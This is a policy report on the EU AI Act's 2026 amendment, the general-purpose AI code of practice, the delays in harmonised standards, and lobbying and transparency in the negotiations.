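The negotiators compromised on two smaller deadlines. Providers of generative AI systems already on the market before August 2026 must start marking their output in a machine-readable way by 2 December 2026. Parliament had wanted 2 November 2026 and the Council 2 February 2027. Each country must have a regulatory sandbox by 2 August 2027, a year later than under the original law but four months earlier than the Council had wanted.

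### Registration and staff training

The Commission had proposed ending providers' duty to register a system with a listed use if they considered it exempt from the high-risk rules. CADE's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules* reports that the Council's mandate kept this duty. The final law also keeps it.

The amendment shortens the database entry for systems that providers consider exempt. Providers must still name the condition they rely on, but they no longer have to summarise why it applies or list the countries where the system is available. A hospital worker could look up a provider's claim that its tool for checking nurses' licences performs a "narrow procedural task", but not the reasoning behind the claim. Authorities can still ask for the provider's full assessment, so they lose less than outsiders do, although they also lose a quick way of spotting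 weak claims.

The rule on AI training for staff changed in a similar way. The 2024 law required companies to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. The Commission wanted to replace this with a duty on governments and on itself to encourage training. Under the final law, companies must still "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

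### One supervisor for a company's own models

The AI Office, the Commission department that oversees general-purpose models, is now "exclusively competent" to supervise most AI systems that a company builds on its own model. If OpenAI sells a chatbot based on an OpenAI model, the AI Office supervises both, but a national authority supervises a hiring tool that another firm builds on the same model. The AI Office also has sole charge of AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines.

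National authorities keep responsibility for some systems built on a company's own model. These exceptions cover systems in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, along with certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

Parliament wanted national authorities to be able to step in when the AI Office took no action. The negotiators kept the AI Office's exclusive role but allowed a national authority with sufficient reasons to suspect a breach to ask it to look into the matter. The AI Office has four months to announce that it will act or explain why it will not.

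The AI Office can inspect business premises, order companies to give it access to their systems, and impose fines. It can also charge a daily penalty of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover until the company complies. These powers don't change what providers must do, but they do mean that a staff shortage in one office could leave the largest companies' systems unsupervised. The law calls for "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the EU budget.

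### The ban on non-consensual intimate images

Spain proposed the new ban in the Council; it was not in the Commission's proposal. By mid-April, Parliament and the Council had agreed that the ban should cover both intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, and they wanted to keep it narrow. In the Council's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Slovenia supported Spain's proposal but warned against duplicating existing EU laws.

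An app sold for undressing people in photographs is easy to ban because that is its purpose. General image generators are harder, since many could produce such pictures although nobody sells them for that. For these systems, the ban in the adopted Article 5 is in practice a technical safety requirement. A provider may not put one on the market if users can get the prohibited material as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical changes, and the system also lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" to reliably prevent this and to correct misuse.

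The negotiators described possible safeguards in a recital. Providers can clean the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter what users ask for and what the system produces, and detect abuse. They can also restrict how people may use the system and let people report harmful images. None of these measures is compulsory, and the right combination depends on the system and how its provider distributes it. For instance, a company can watch for misuse of a model it runs on its own website, but has much less control over an open-source model it has released.

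The list of safeguards hardly changed between the draft of 30 April and the final law, but other wording did:

| Point | Draft, 30 April | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|
| Type of duty | "an obligation of means rather than ends" | Phrase gone; providers must implement "reasonable and adequate" measures |
| How far safeguards must cut the risk | "sufficiently reduce" it, with "as feasible" still in brackets | "sufficiently reduce" it |
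| Edits that do not make an image more intimate | Allowed, but only according to a recital | Allowed by the article itself |
| Body parts visible through wet or transparent clothing | Expressly covered | Not mentioned |
| Testing whether a system can produce child abuse material | Exception still in brackets | Exception kept, where national law provides a defence |

A duty of means requires a proper effort, while a duty of result requires success. A doctor, for example, usually has to treat a patient competently but does not have to cure them. Removing the phrase probably changes little, because the article still judges a provider by its safeguards and not by whether a prohibited image appears. A company with strong filters does not break the law when one user finds an obscure way round them, as long as it takes reasonable steps to correct the problem.

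Under the same recital, however, safeguards are adequate only if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A filter that users can defeat by rewording a request would be unlikely to meet this standard. The absence of "as feasible" also leaves a provider less room to argue that it did what it could.

The exception for testing matters to companies that want to comply, because they cannot show a safeguard works without trying to defeat it. But the exception depends on national law, so the same test may be lawful in one country but not another.

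The ban applies from 2 December 2026. It also covers organisations that use an AI system to make such material. The AI Act does not count people who use AI privately as "deployers", so someone who privately makes a fake nude image of a neighbour may break criminal law but not this ban.

### Judging the changes

The table applies the three tests of dilution to the amendment, with the 2024 law as the baseline.

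| Change | Covers fewer systems or companies? | Requires less? | Later date or weaker instrument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New dates for high-risk systems | Yes, systems launched before them | No | Yes |
| Safety components | Yes, probably slightly | No | No |
| Switching off duplicated requirements | No | Not if the Commission judges equivalence correctly | Yes, a Commission act can limit the law |
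| Machinery moved to Section B | Yes, organisations that use the machines | Depends on the Commission's rules | Yes, from the law to a delegated act |
| Registration of exempt systems | No | Yes | No |
| AI training for staff | No | Yes | No |
| Marking of AI-generated content | No | No | Yes, by four months for existing systems |
| AI Office's exclusive role | No | No | No |
| Ban on intimate images and child abuse material | No, it adds a duty | No | No |

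The amendment also tightened a little-noticed rule for cases where a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must now tell that company about the system's known limitations and the ways it can fail, and give the company access for testing. Authorities can fine providers that do not cooperate. The original provider can still avoid these duties by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

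The final law is stricter than the Commission's 2025 proposal on registration and staff training, and it adds the ban. It is weaker on machinery, because the Commission had not proposed to amend the Machinery Regulation. It is stricter on products than Parliament's mandate, since eleven of the twelve laws stayed in Section A.

### The case for and against the amendment

The best argument for the amendment is that the standards companies would use to meet the high-risk requirements were late, as were many of the national authorities that would enforce those requirements. Without a delay, companies would have had to interpret broad duties on data quality and accuracy by themselves, and might have had to redo the work once the standards appeared. This argument supports a later start, but not a shorter database entry or a different regime for machinery.

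The argument for transferring machinery is that it faces duplicate requirements, but the amendment is not entirely consistent on this point. One recital describes the AI Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them", because it deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. Another justifies the transfer on the grounds that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation "might lead to overlaps". Both could be true if the duties differ but the paperwork is similar. However, combined procedures, which the Presidency had already offered, would then solve much of the problem. The Presidency's note of 30 April does not estimate what the overlap costs.

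Some critics think the amendment did too little for business. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates and asks too much of high-risk systems. It calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU has only given itself more time. The amendment's text partly supports this. For the eleven product laws still in Section A and for all the listed uses, the technical requirements are almost the same as in 2024 but start later. The criticism fits machinery less well, because machinery manufacturers will follow a different set of rules.

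Others object that the amendment weakens protection. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency braking fails to recognise a person stepping out from behind a stack of boxes. No record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Ståhl and Romani warn that workers face two years of uncertainty while the Commission writes the new rules, and that technical standards cannot replace legal protection in the meantime. They also fear that any further narrowing of the definition of "safety component" could exclude systems such as this brake.

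The adopted definition still covers the brake, because the brake's purpose is to prevent injuries and its failure would endanger people. Keeping machinery in Section A would also not have made the forklift's requirements start before the Commission's deadline, since they would have started on 2 August 2028, the same day by which the Commission's new rules must apply. From that date, the AI Act's requirements will apply automatically to high-risk AI in a lift, but the forklift's manufacturer will have to meet equivalent ones only if the Commission has written them.

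## Technical detail left to standards, codes of practice and Commission acts

The negotiators also left technical rules for others to write in areas beyond AI in machinery. The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it does not specify how often a tool that ranks job applicants may be wrong. It also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but no article lists those risks.

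In November 2023, when governments were divided over foundation models, the Presidency proposed that codes of practice should identify "the type and nature of the systemic risks" and set out how to assess them. The final law kept this approach. The open wording made agreement easier because negotiators could accept a duty to assess systemic risks without deciding whether it covered, for example, discrimination as well as help with building weapons.

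### Who controls each instrument

| Instrument | Who writes it | Who can stop it | Effect on a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Experts in private standards bodies, at the Commission's request | National standards bodies, by vote, or the Commission, by not accepting it | Voluntary, but following it creates a presumption of compliance |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | Independent experts appointed by the Commission | The Commission and the AI Board, by finding it inadequate | Voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it complies |
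| Guidelines | The Commission | Nobody outside the Commission | Not binding |
| Delegated or implementing act | The Commission | Parliament or the Council for a delegated act, national officials for an implementing act | Binding |

Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards for high-risk systems. Their members are national standards organisations, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The European Commission requests the standards, attends meetings as an observer and reviews the results. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements. Systems that follow a standard are presumed to comply with the law only once the Commission publishes a reference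 to the standard in the Official Journal. Parliament or a member state can still object after that.

The Commission has used guidelines to explain the prohibitions and the definition of an AI system. Courts and companies can disagree with its reading.

Parliament and the Council disputed the choice between delegated and implementing acts because it determines who can block the Commission. Five of the six disputed powers on the Council of the EU's list of November 2023 concerned general-purpose AI, where negotiators had left the most questions open. The Commission ultimately got the power to approve codes of practice through implementing acts, so members of Parliament who thought a code too weak could criticise it but not block it.

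### Systemic risk, from Article 55 to the code

Article 55 states the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk in one sentence. The Presidency's draft of November 2023 had almost the same sentence, but it covered only risks from a model's release and use. The final law also covers risks from a model's development, such as theft of the model during training.

The negotiators also changed the legal effect of a code of practice. In the November draft, following an approved code would have created a presumption of compliance. In the final law, only a harmonised standard creates that presumption, and developers can use a code to demonstrate compliance until a standard exists. This made a code less valuable to developers but left the AI Office freer to question them.

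The Commission appointed three chairs and six vice-chairs to write the code's chapter on safety and security. They published it on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline in the law. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) turn the legal duties into ten commitments. Suppose a developer has trained a model that might be able to attack the software controlling a power grid. Under the code, the developer has to:

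- follow a written safety framework that defines levels of dangerous capability and explains how much risk the company will accept;
- look for systemic risks, always including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- test the model and estimate how likely and how severe the harm could be;
- add safeguards or hold the model back if the risk is too high;
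- protect the model against theft;
- report the results to the AI Office.

Some of these commitments are much more specific than the law. Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under the code, they have two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and ten days if someone dies. The code also brings back outside testing, which the negotiators had dropped from the law. Independent evaluators must test the model unless it is as safe as a comparable model or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

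The code is less exact about results because it lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. Two companies could run the same tests on equally dangerous models, and only one might release its model. The AI Office can challenge a developer's decision about acceptable risk, but the code sets no common limit for it to apply.

The most visible change between drafts was in which risks developers had to examine. The first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The third, from March 2025, moved it to a list of additional risks for developers to consider, and it is not among the four compulsory risks in the final code. This weakens the first draft's requirement, because a developer can now conclude that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk and examine it no further. The number of safety commitments also fell, from 16 in the third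 draft to ten in the final code, but this overstates the change because the chairs merged several of them. For example, protection for staff who report dangers, previously a separate commitment, became part of Commitment 8, on responsibility within the company.

Commitment 8 also shows that a code can need further explanation. It requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. They must also give the people in these roles enough money, staff, information and computing power. More than a year after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examined how developers should interpret these rules and offered a detailed checklist, so a developer trying to follow one sentence of the law may consult both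 the code and a study of it.

### Who signed and what happens now

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that had signed the whole code by September 2026. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, the two start-ups that France and Germany had wanted to protect from binding rules. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the large Chinese developers are not on the list.

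Companies that have not signed the code must still obey the law and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, demonstrate compliance by other means. One critic of the code, an unnamed participant in the standards work, objected that "no model will be forced to comply". The code is indeed voluntary, but companies subject to Article 55 must comply with it whether or not they sign.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, though developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The first requests will be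 a better test of the code of practice than the number of signatures, because a company can sign and still do the minimum.

### Quality management and the late standards

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, before the AI Act was final. The request covers accuracy, robustness and most other requirements for high-risk systems, but the standard on quality management has the best-documented history. The quality management rules in Article 17 require providers of high-risk systems to have written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring them.

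ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, existed by the end of 2023. US technology companies pushed JTC 21 to use it, according to an expert quoted in *Bias baked in* (2025) by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and was also the editor for the European work. The dispute over whether to use the standard delayed the start of that work by more than a year. The committee then agreed to go through the international standard line by line and depart from it where the AI Act required something else.

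The main obstacle was the meaning of "risk". In ISO/IEC 42001 it means risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects older applicants, a company using the international definition could weigh possible lawsuits against the money the tool saves. Under the AI Act, it must start with the harm to the applicants. The Commission concluded that the international standard was unsuitable for Article 17. Adopting it would have been faster but weakened the requirement, so at least part of this delay protected the law's content.

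Other standards were also in difficulty. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their structure and how they fitted together. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport, convenor of the working group responsible for the standard on bias in training data, outlined its draft. The section on how to measure bias had the words "help welcomed" beside it.

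The draft standard on quality management went out for public comment in October 2025. By February 2026, the Commission had not accepted any standard for the AI Act. The law allows it to adopt replacement rules, called "common specifications", when standards are missing or inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay but had no plans to write such specifications and preferred to consider guidance. Legislators then postponed the high-risk requirements.

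The extra time may not be enough. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) estimate in *Making digital regulation work* that companies need at least 12 months to put the standards into practice. Two of the three work for an AI company or an investor's policy institute, so they have an interest in longer deadlines. If the estimate is right, standards published after early December 2026 will come too late for companies that must comply from 2 December 2027.

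### Who took part

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 people, mainly from their LinkedIn profiles.

| Type of organisation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together make up 55% of the sampled members. The sample is incomplete, since the Commission put the membership at more than 200. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect bias in the sample, but consultants may be more likely than civil servants to advertise such work online.

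The Commission cites a different result. In a survey that JTC 21's own group on inclusiveness began in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two results may be compatible. Corporate Europe Observatory's sample included 24 consultants and 65 people from outside corporations and consultancies. If seven of the consultants had called themselves independent, they and the 65 would have formed a majority. Without a published list of members and their clients, neither result is enough to establish which group is larger.

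A company can have more influence than its membership of any one committee suggests, because national delegations vote on the standards and companies with offices in several countries can join several national committees. Industry holds more than half the seats on the French committee, while civil society has 4%. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members come from industry. One expert described a meeting in which people from seven countries made the same point and turned out to have the same line manager. This is a single anonymous account, but a consumer representative also recalled employees of one company supporting each other from different delegations.

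Four organisations receive EU money to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, but they have no vote. The European Trade Union Confederation gets about €366,000 a year for all its standards work, only part of which concerns AI. These groups still have some influence, because the small-business organisation leads the working group for the risk management and quality management standards, and the trade unions lead the group on inclusiveness.

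The code attracted more people. The Commission received 430 submissions, and Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, puts the number of participants at nearly 1,000. But developers had workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs that other participants could not attend. The Presidency's draft of November 2023 already provided a basis for this, since it allowed the Commission to invite developers and national authorities "to participate" while civil society could only "support the process". In the same draft, the Presidency accepted Parliament's idea of an advisory forum balanced between commercial and non-commercial interests. The forum did not hold its second meeting until November 2026, 16 months after the code appeared.

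### How the Commission and the chairs replied

The Commission defends the standards process on the grounds that technical standards need industry's knowledge and that companies are their main users. It rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to this process, because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. This is a good reason to let companies take part, but not to let them do so without disclosing whom they represent.

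JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, acknowledged that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profit groups and that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements.

Two chairs of the code's working groups, Yoshua Bengio and Nuria Oliver, defended the first draft by pointing out that mostly non-European developers would have to follow some basic rules and reduce risks they were best placed to address. The chairs of the safety chapter described themselves as independent experts in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute. Their independence answers the charge that companies wrote the code, but not the complaint about unequal access to those who wrote it. Critics are unlikely to have been reassured when Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told developers, according to IAPP, that the code was "aligned with their needs".

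On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman closed an inquiry into AI standards that began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. The Ombudsman found no maladministration, accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards, and encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Legislators may be able to go further, since the Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026).

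### Weaker duties or more exact ones

For systemic risk, the code defined the duty more precisely than any text the negotiators had discussed. They probably could not have written comparable rules in the last weeks of 2023, and a testing method fixed in law would soon have become outdated. However, the code is voluntary and allows exceptions, so it only partly makes up for the loss of the outside testing planned in October 2023.

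Leaving detail to standards did not in itself weaken the high-risk requirements, because the Commission's 2021 proposal already relied on standards and neither legislator tried to write the technical methods into the law. The harm came from delays in the standards, which gave legislators their main reason to postpone the requirements. The substance of the requirements could still become weaker if the finished standards let companies follow a procedure without achieving the intended result. For example, a provider could complete every required bias check and still sell a biased system.

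Experts can make a legal duty more precise only if the question is technical. They are well placed to decide how to measure a hiring tool's error rate, but not how many qualified applicants it may wrongly reject, because that is a choice about whose interests matter. Before the vote on the AI Act, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, urged members of the European Parliament to ask how much political power they were handing to private organisations.

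The negotiators left the detail on energy use for later, and it has been slow to arrive. In November 2023 the Presidency asked governments whether codes could cover how to measure the energy that models consume. The final law requires developers to document energy consumption and lets the Commission set the method in a delegated act. In October 2026 the European Ombudsman was still urging the Commission to deliver what the law had intended (*Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

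## Who has access to the negotiations

Companies can join the committees that write AI standards, but they could not attend the meetings in which the EU institutions negotiated the AI Act. Campaign groups, researchers and members of national parliaments could not attend either. To influence the negotiations, outsiders have to find out what the negotiators are discussing and then reach someone who takes part. Large companies are best placed to do both, but it is much harder to show that this changed the law.

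### Forum by forum

| Forum | In the room | Who receives the documents | How outsiders learn of them and make their case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working party | Officials from 27 governments, the Commission, the Council's secretariat | All governments and the Commission | Leaks and paid news services; papers to ministries and attachés |
| Coreper | Ambassadors or their deputies, the Commission, the secretariat | The same | Leaks and published agendas; pressure on ministers at home |
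| Parliament's team | Rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs, committee chairs, advisers | The team and its staff | Rapporteurs' oral reports in committee; meetings with members |
| Political trilogue | Parliament's team, the Presidency, the Commission | The negotiators, and other governments through Coreper | Press statements and leaks; contacts before the meeting |
| Technical meeting | Staff of the three institutions | The same staff and their superiors | Mostly personal contacts |

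Most members of Parliament also do not take part in the negotiations. They depend on the rapporteur's oral report and their own group's shadow rapporteur for information until the finished deal comes to a vote. Information does not always reach every political group, according to *Transparency of the EU legislative process* (2025), a briefing by the environmental law organisation ClientEarth.

National parliaments receive the Commission's proposal and can press their own ministers, but how much they see afterwards depends on national rules. Smaller governments have a seat in the Council's meetings and can comment in writing. According to the merged table from the Council of the EU, 21 delegations commented on the second draft of the 2026 amendment, including Malta, Latvia, Estonia and Slovenia. Apart from Cyprus, which held the Presidency, the countries that did not comment were Bulgaria,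 Croatia, Lithuania, Luxembourg and Romania. Size alone therefore does not explain who commented, although a deadline of about a week is probably harder to meet for a ministry with one AI specialist.

For people outside the negotiations, a news subscription may be the best source. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* draws on 226 pages of national comments from February 2026 that its journalists had seen. ClientEarth argues that such informal access favours lobby groups with money and contacts, because official replies to document requests can arrive after the deal is made.

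### What businesses and others wanted

The best evidence on what outsiders wanted comes from a public consultation that the Commission held between February and June 2020, before it drafted the AI Act. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analyses 505 of the 1,216 submissions, excluding those from private citizens, organisations outside the EU and anyone who could not be identified.

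Respondents had rated six worries about AI and six possible legal requirements from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). Tallberg and colleagues averaged each set of answers and compared the groups:

| Group | Concern about AI | Support for strict requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions | 4.57 | 4.76 |

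Businesses wanted less regulation than other groups but did not oppose it. The gap between businesses and other groups was wider in countries with a strong commercial AI sector. Technology companies did not differ significantly from other businesses in how strict they wanted the law to be. Five of the six requirements, including human oversight and good training data, later became duties for high-risk AI systems.

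These answers predate ChatGPT by more than two years, and respondents can easily call a requirement "important" before anyone has written down what it would involve. A company that supported accuracy rules in 2020 could still oppose a particular one in 2023. The study also measures only preferences, not whether anyone acted on them.

### Who got a meeting

*Byte by byte*, published by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory shortly before the final trilogue of 2023, is the main source on lobbying during the negotiations. It draws on counts of declared meetings, interviews, and documents obtained through access requests. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Google alone had ten meetings with commissioners and their close advisers.

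For Parliament, the researchers used meeting data collected on 12 October 2023 and searched two fields of each entry for "AI" or similar terms in any language. They found 277 meetings that year, 225 of them before Parliament's vote in June.

According to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), 114 of the 138 participants in five "reality check" workshops were companies and nine were civil society organisations. The Commission held these workshops while drafting its 2025 digital package, which included the AI amendment.

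| Channel | Business | Civil society | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallberg and colleagues' sample of the 2020 consultation | 40% | 22% | 17% |
| Parliament members' meetings on AI, 2023 | 67% | About 10% | Not given |
| Senior Commission officials' meetings on AI, 2023 | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| Commission workshops, 2025 | 83% | 7% | Not given |

Business had a much larger share of the meetings than of the consultation responses. Anyone could respond to the consultation, but a meeting took place only if an official agreed to it. The counts do not show how many requests officials turned down, so part of the difference may come from who asked for meetings. A courtesy call also counts the same as a two-hour discussion of Article 9.

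Parliament's busiest month was March 2023, with 67 meetings. That month, the rapporteurs proposed classing systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk, but Parliament later chose lighter, separate duties for foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the lobbying appears to have worked. It may have, but the centre-right member Axel Voss also objected that the proposal would make harmless activities high-risk, and the rapporteurs needed a majority. A controversial proposal attracts both lobbyists and political opponents, so the timing doesn't show how much each affected the outcome.

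### What companies asked for in 2023

Technology companies sent position papers to member states during the trilogues, and Corporate Europe Observatory obtained copies from the Swedish government. Meta's paper was 134 pages long and copied the format of the negotiators' four-column table, with "Meta's suggestion" in place of the draft agreement. An official who liked a suggestion could have pasted it directly into the matching row of the negotiators' table.

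Some of the companies' requests can be checked against the law. The second row below uses the definition of a general-purpose model quoted in *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024).

| Request | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Remove references to independent experts (Microsoft) | Developers may test models with their own staff |
| Exempt models that are not on the market (Microsoft) | Excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release |
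| Report energy efficiency, not environmental impact (Microsoft) | Developers document energy consumption |
| Show authorities the reasons for a high-risk exemption only on request (Microsoft) | The same, but providers must also register the system |
| Drop the disclosure of copyrighted training data (Google, Microsoft) | Kept, and widened to all training content |
| Reject a special tier for advanced models (Google) | Kept |

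Microsoft got more of what it wanted than Google did, at least on this list, but others, including governments, wanted the same things. The US government suggested in August 2023 that outside experts need only be "sufficiently" independent, and France, Germany and Italy later opposed any binding rules for foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory also made its claim that large technology companies had "largely succeeded" before the final deal, in which the companies lost on copyright and on the top tier.

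Microsoft seems to have known early what the negotiators were considering. In a paper dated 13 October 2023, it asked them to regulate only the most capable models "on the market and anticipated". The press reported the plan for such a tier on 17 October, the date of the Presidency's note to Coreper. Corporate Europe Observatory infers that Microsoft had inside information. The Presidency had been consulting governments until 12 October, so many officials could have told Microsoft about the plan. But Microsoft did not get its main request, because the final law gives every developer of a general-purpose model some duties.

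### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments

Mistral AI had a direct link to French politics through Cédric O, a former digital minister and co-founding adviser to the company. O wrote that Parliament's rules would in effect prevent European language models from emerging, and he helped start an open letter, signed by 150 companies, against the rules. He also sat on a French government committee on AI with Mistral's co-founder Arthur Mensch and representatives of Google and Meta. President Emmanuel Macron then lobbied openly for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral, according to Chun and colleagues.

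There is less evidence on Aleph Alpha. A source familiar with the trilogues told Corporate Europe Observatory that Germany increasingly supported the French position. German economy minister Robert Habeck told diplomats and industry representatives from France, Germany and Italy that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing its own AI. Neither statement shows what Aleph Alpha asked for.

Both governments had their own reasons to protect a national start-up, so they may have needed little persuading. The evidence of Mistral's influence consists of overlapping roles and public statements. It does not include minutes of the company requesting a change that France then proposed in the Council.

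Mistral, a small French company, wanted similar things on foundation models to its much larger American competitors. Its founders had worked at Google and Meta, and its investors included Google's former head, Eric Schmidt. The lobbying was therefore not simply a matter of American companies working against European interests.

### What researchers and safety organisations obtained

Academics had one of the 97 senior Commission meetings, but some of their wording is in the law. In a paper, Stanford University researchers had used the term "foundation model" for any model that learns from a wide range of data, usually through "self-supervision at scale", and that developers can then put to many different uses. In self-supervision, a model learns from data that people have not labelled, for example by predicting the next word. Parliament largely followed this definition of foundation models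 in 2023, and the final definition of a general-purpose model still contains the phrase "self-supervision at scale".

The computing threshold also began as a proposal from AI governance researchers, but politicians set the number. Chun and colleagues report that 10²⁵ operations was a compromise between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶, apparently the figures favoured by Parliament and the Commission respectively. If so, negotiators were bargaining over how many companies the threshold would cover.

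Safety organisations also gave negotiators estimates of who the rules would affect. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, calculated that about ten providers would fall into the top tier discussed in October 2023. Such estimates could make strict rules easier to accept by suggesting that few European companies would have to follow them. There is no record of whether they changed any government's mind.

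Researchers and campaigners had less success where they opposed what governments or companies wanted. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who served on a Commission expert group before 2021, proposed "red lines" there for AI that people can no longer control, but the group did not adopt the idea. More than a hundred civil society organisations opposed letting providers judge whether their own systems were high-risk, but the negotiators kept self-assessment. The law also left out a planned requirement for outside testing of the most capable models, though the later code of practice restored part of it.

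### Spending and meetings since 2025

The technology industry's declared spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million a year in 2023 to €151 million in October 2025. *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) takes the latest figure from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. The two groups counted 890 full-time technology lobbyists, 437 of whom had passes to enter Parliament, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. Between January and June 2025, technology companies reported 146 meetings with Commission officials and 232 with members of Parliament. AI was the most common topic, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025).

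LobbyControl's 2026 figure of €73 million is about half the earlier total because it covers only the 23 technology companies and associations that declare at least €1 million a year. Their combined budget has grown by 58% since 2020. Meta declares the most, over €10 million. These budgets cover lobbying on privacy, competition and online content as well as the AI Act.

A match between a lobbying paper and a proposal is weak evidence about the final law, as the 2026 amendment shows. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the Commission's 2025 proposal with industry papers. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association whose members include the largest technology companies, had asked the Commission to abolish the registration of AI systems. The Commission proposed ending registration for systems that providers consider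 exempt. Parliament and the Council then kept the requirement but shortened the entry.

The German AI Association (KIBV, 2026) wrote that several of the proposed changes "directly respond" to its positions. It listed four: an end to the registration duty, a lighter rule on AI training for staff, wider use of regulatory sandboxes, and a start date for the high-risk requirements that depended on whether support was ready. Negotiators restored the registration duty, kept a duty on companies regarding staff training, and set fixed start dates for the high-risk requirements. The association may well have influenced the Commission's proposal, but Parliament and the Council rejected or changed much of what it had welcomed.

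### What officials and lobbyists must disclose

Commissioners, their close advisers and the heads of Commission departments have had to disclose their meetings with lobbyists since 2014, and the Commission extended this requirement to other managers in 2025. Officials below that level, who often draft the articles and attend technical meetings, do not have to disclose theirs.

All members of Parliament have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists since November 2023. Before then, only committee chairs, rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs had to do so, so Corporate Europe Observatory's count for 2023 probably misses some meetings. Members do not have to record what the lobbyist asked for. Outsiders can request documents from the Commission to find this out, but not from individual members. The rule also does not cover the political groups' advisers, who attend technical meetings.

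Rapporteurs must also declare potential conflicts of interest. In *Call to withdraw European Parliament's Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*, Transparency International EU alleged that a rapporteur on the wider digital package had left her earlier work at Meta out of her declaration. These rules depend on members disclosing their own potential conflicts and on someone noticing when they don't.

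The largest disclosure gap is in the Council. No general EU rule requires the attachés in working parties or the ambassadors in Coreper to publish their meetings with lobbyists. Disclosure depends on national law, which is why the Meta and Microsoft papers were obtained through a request to the Swedish government.

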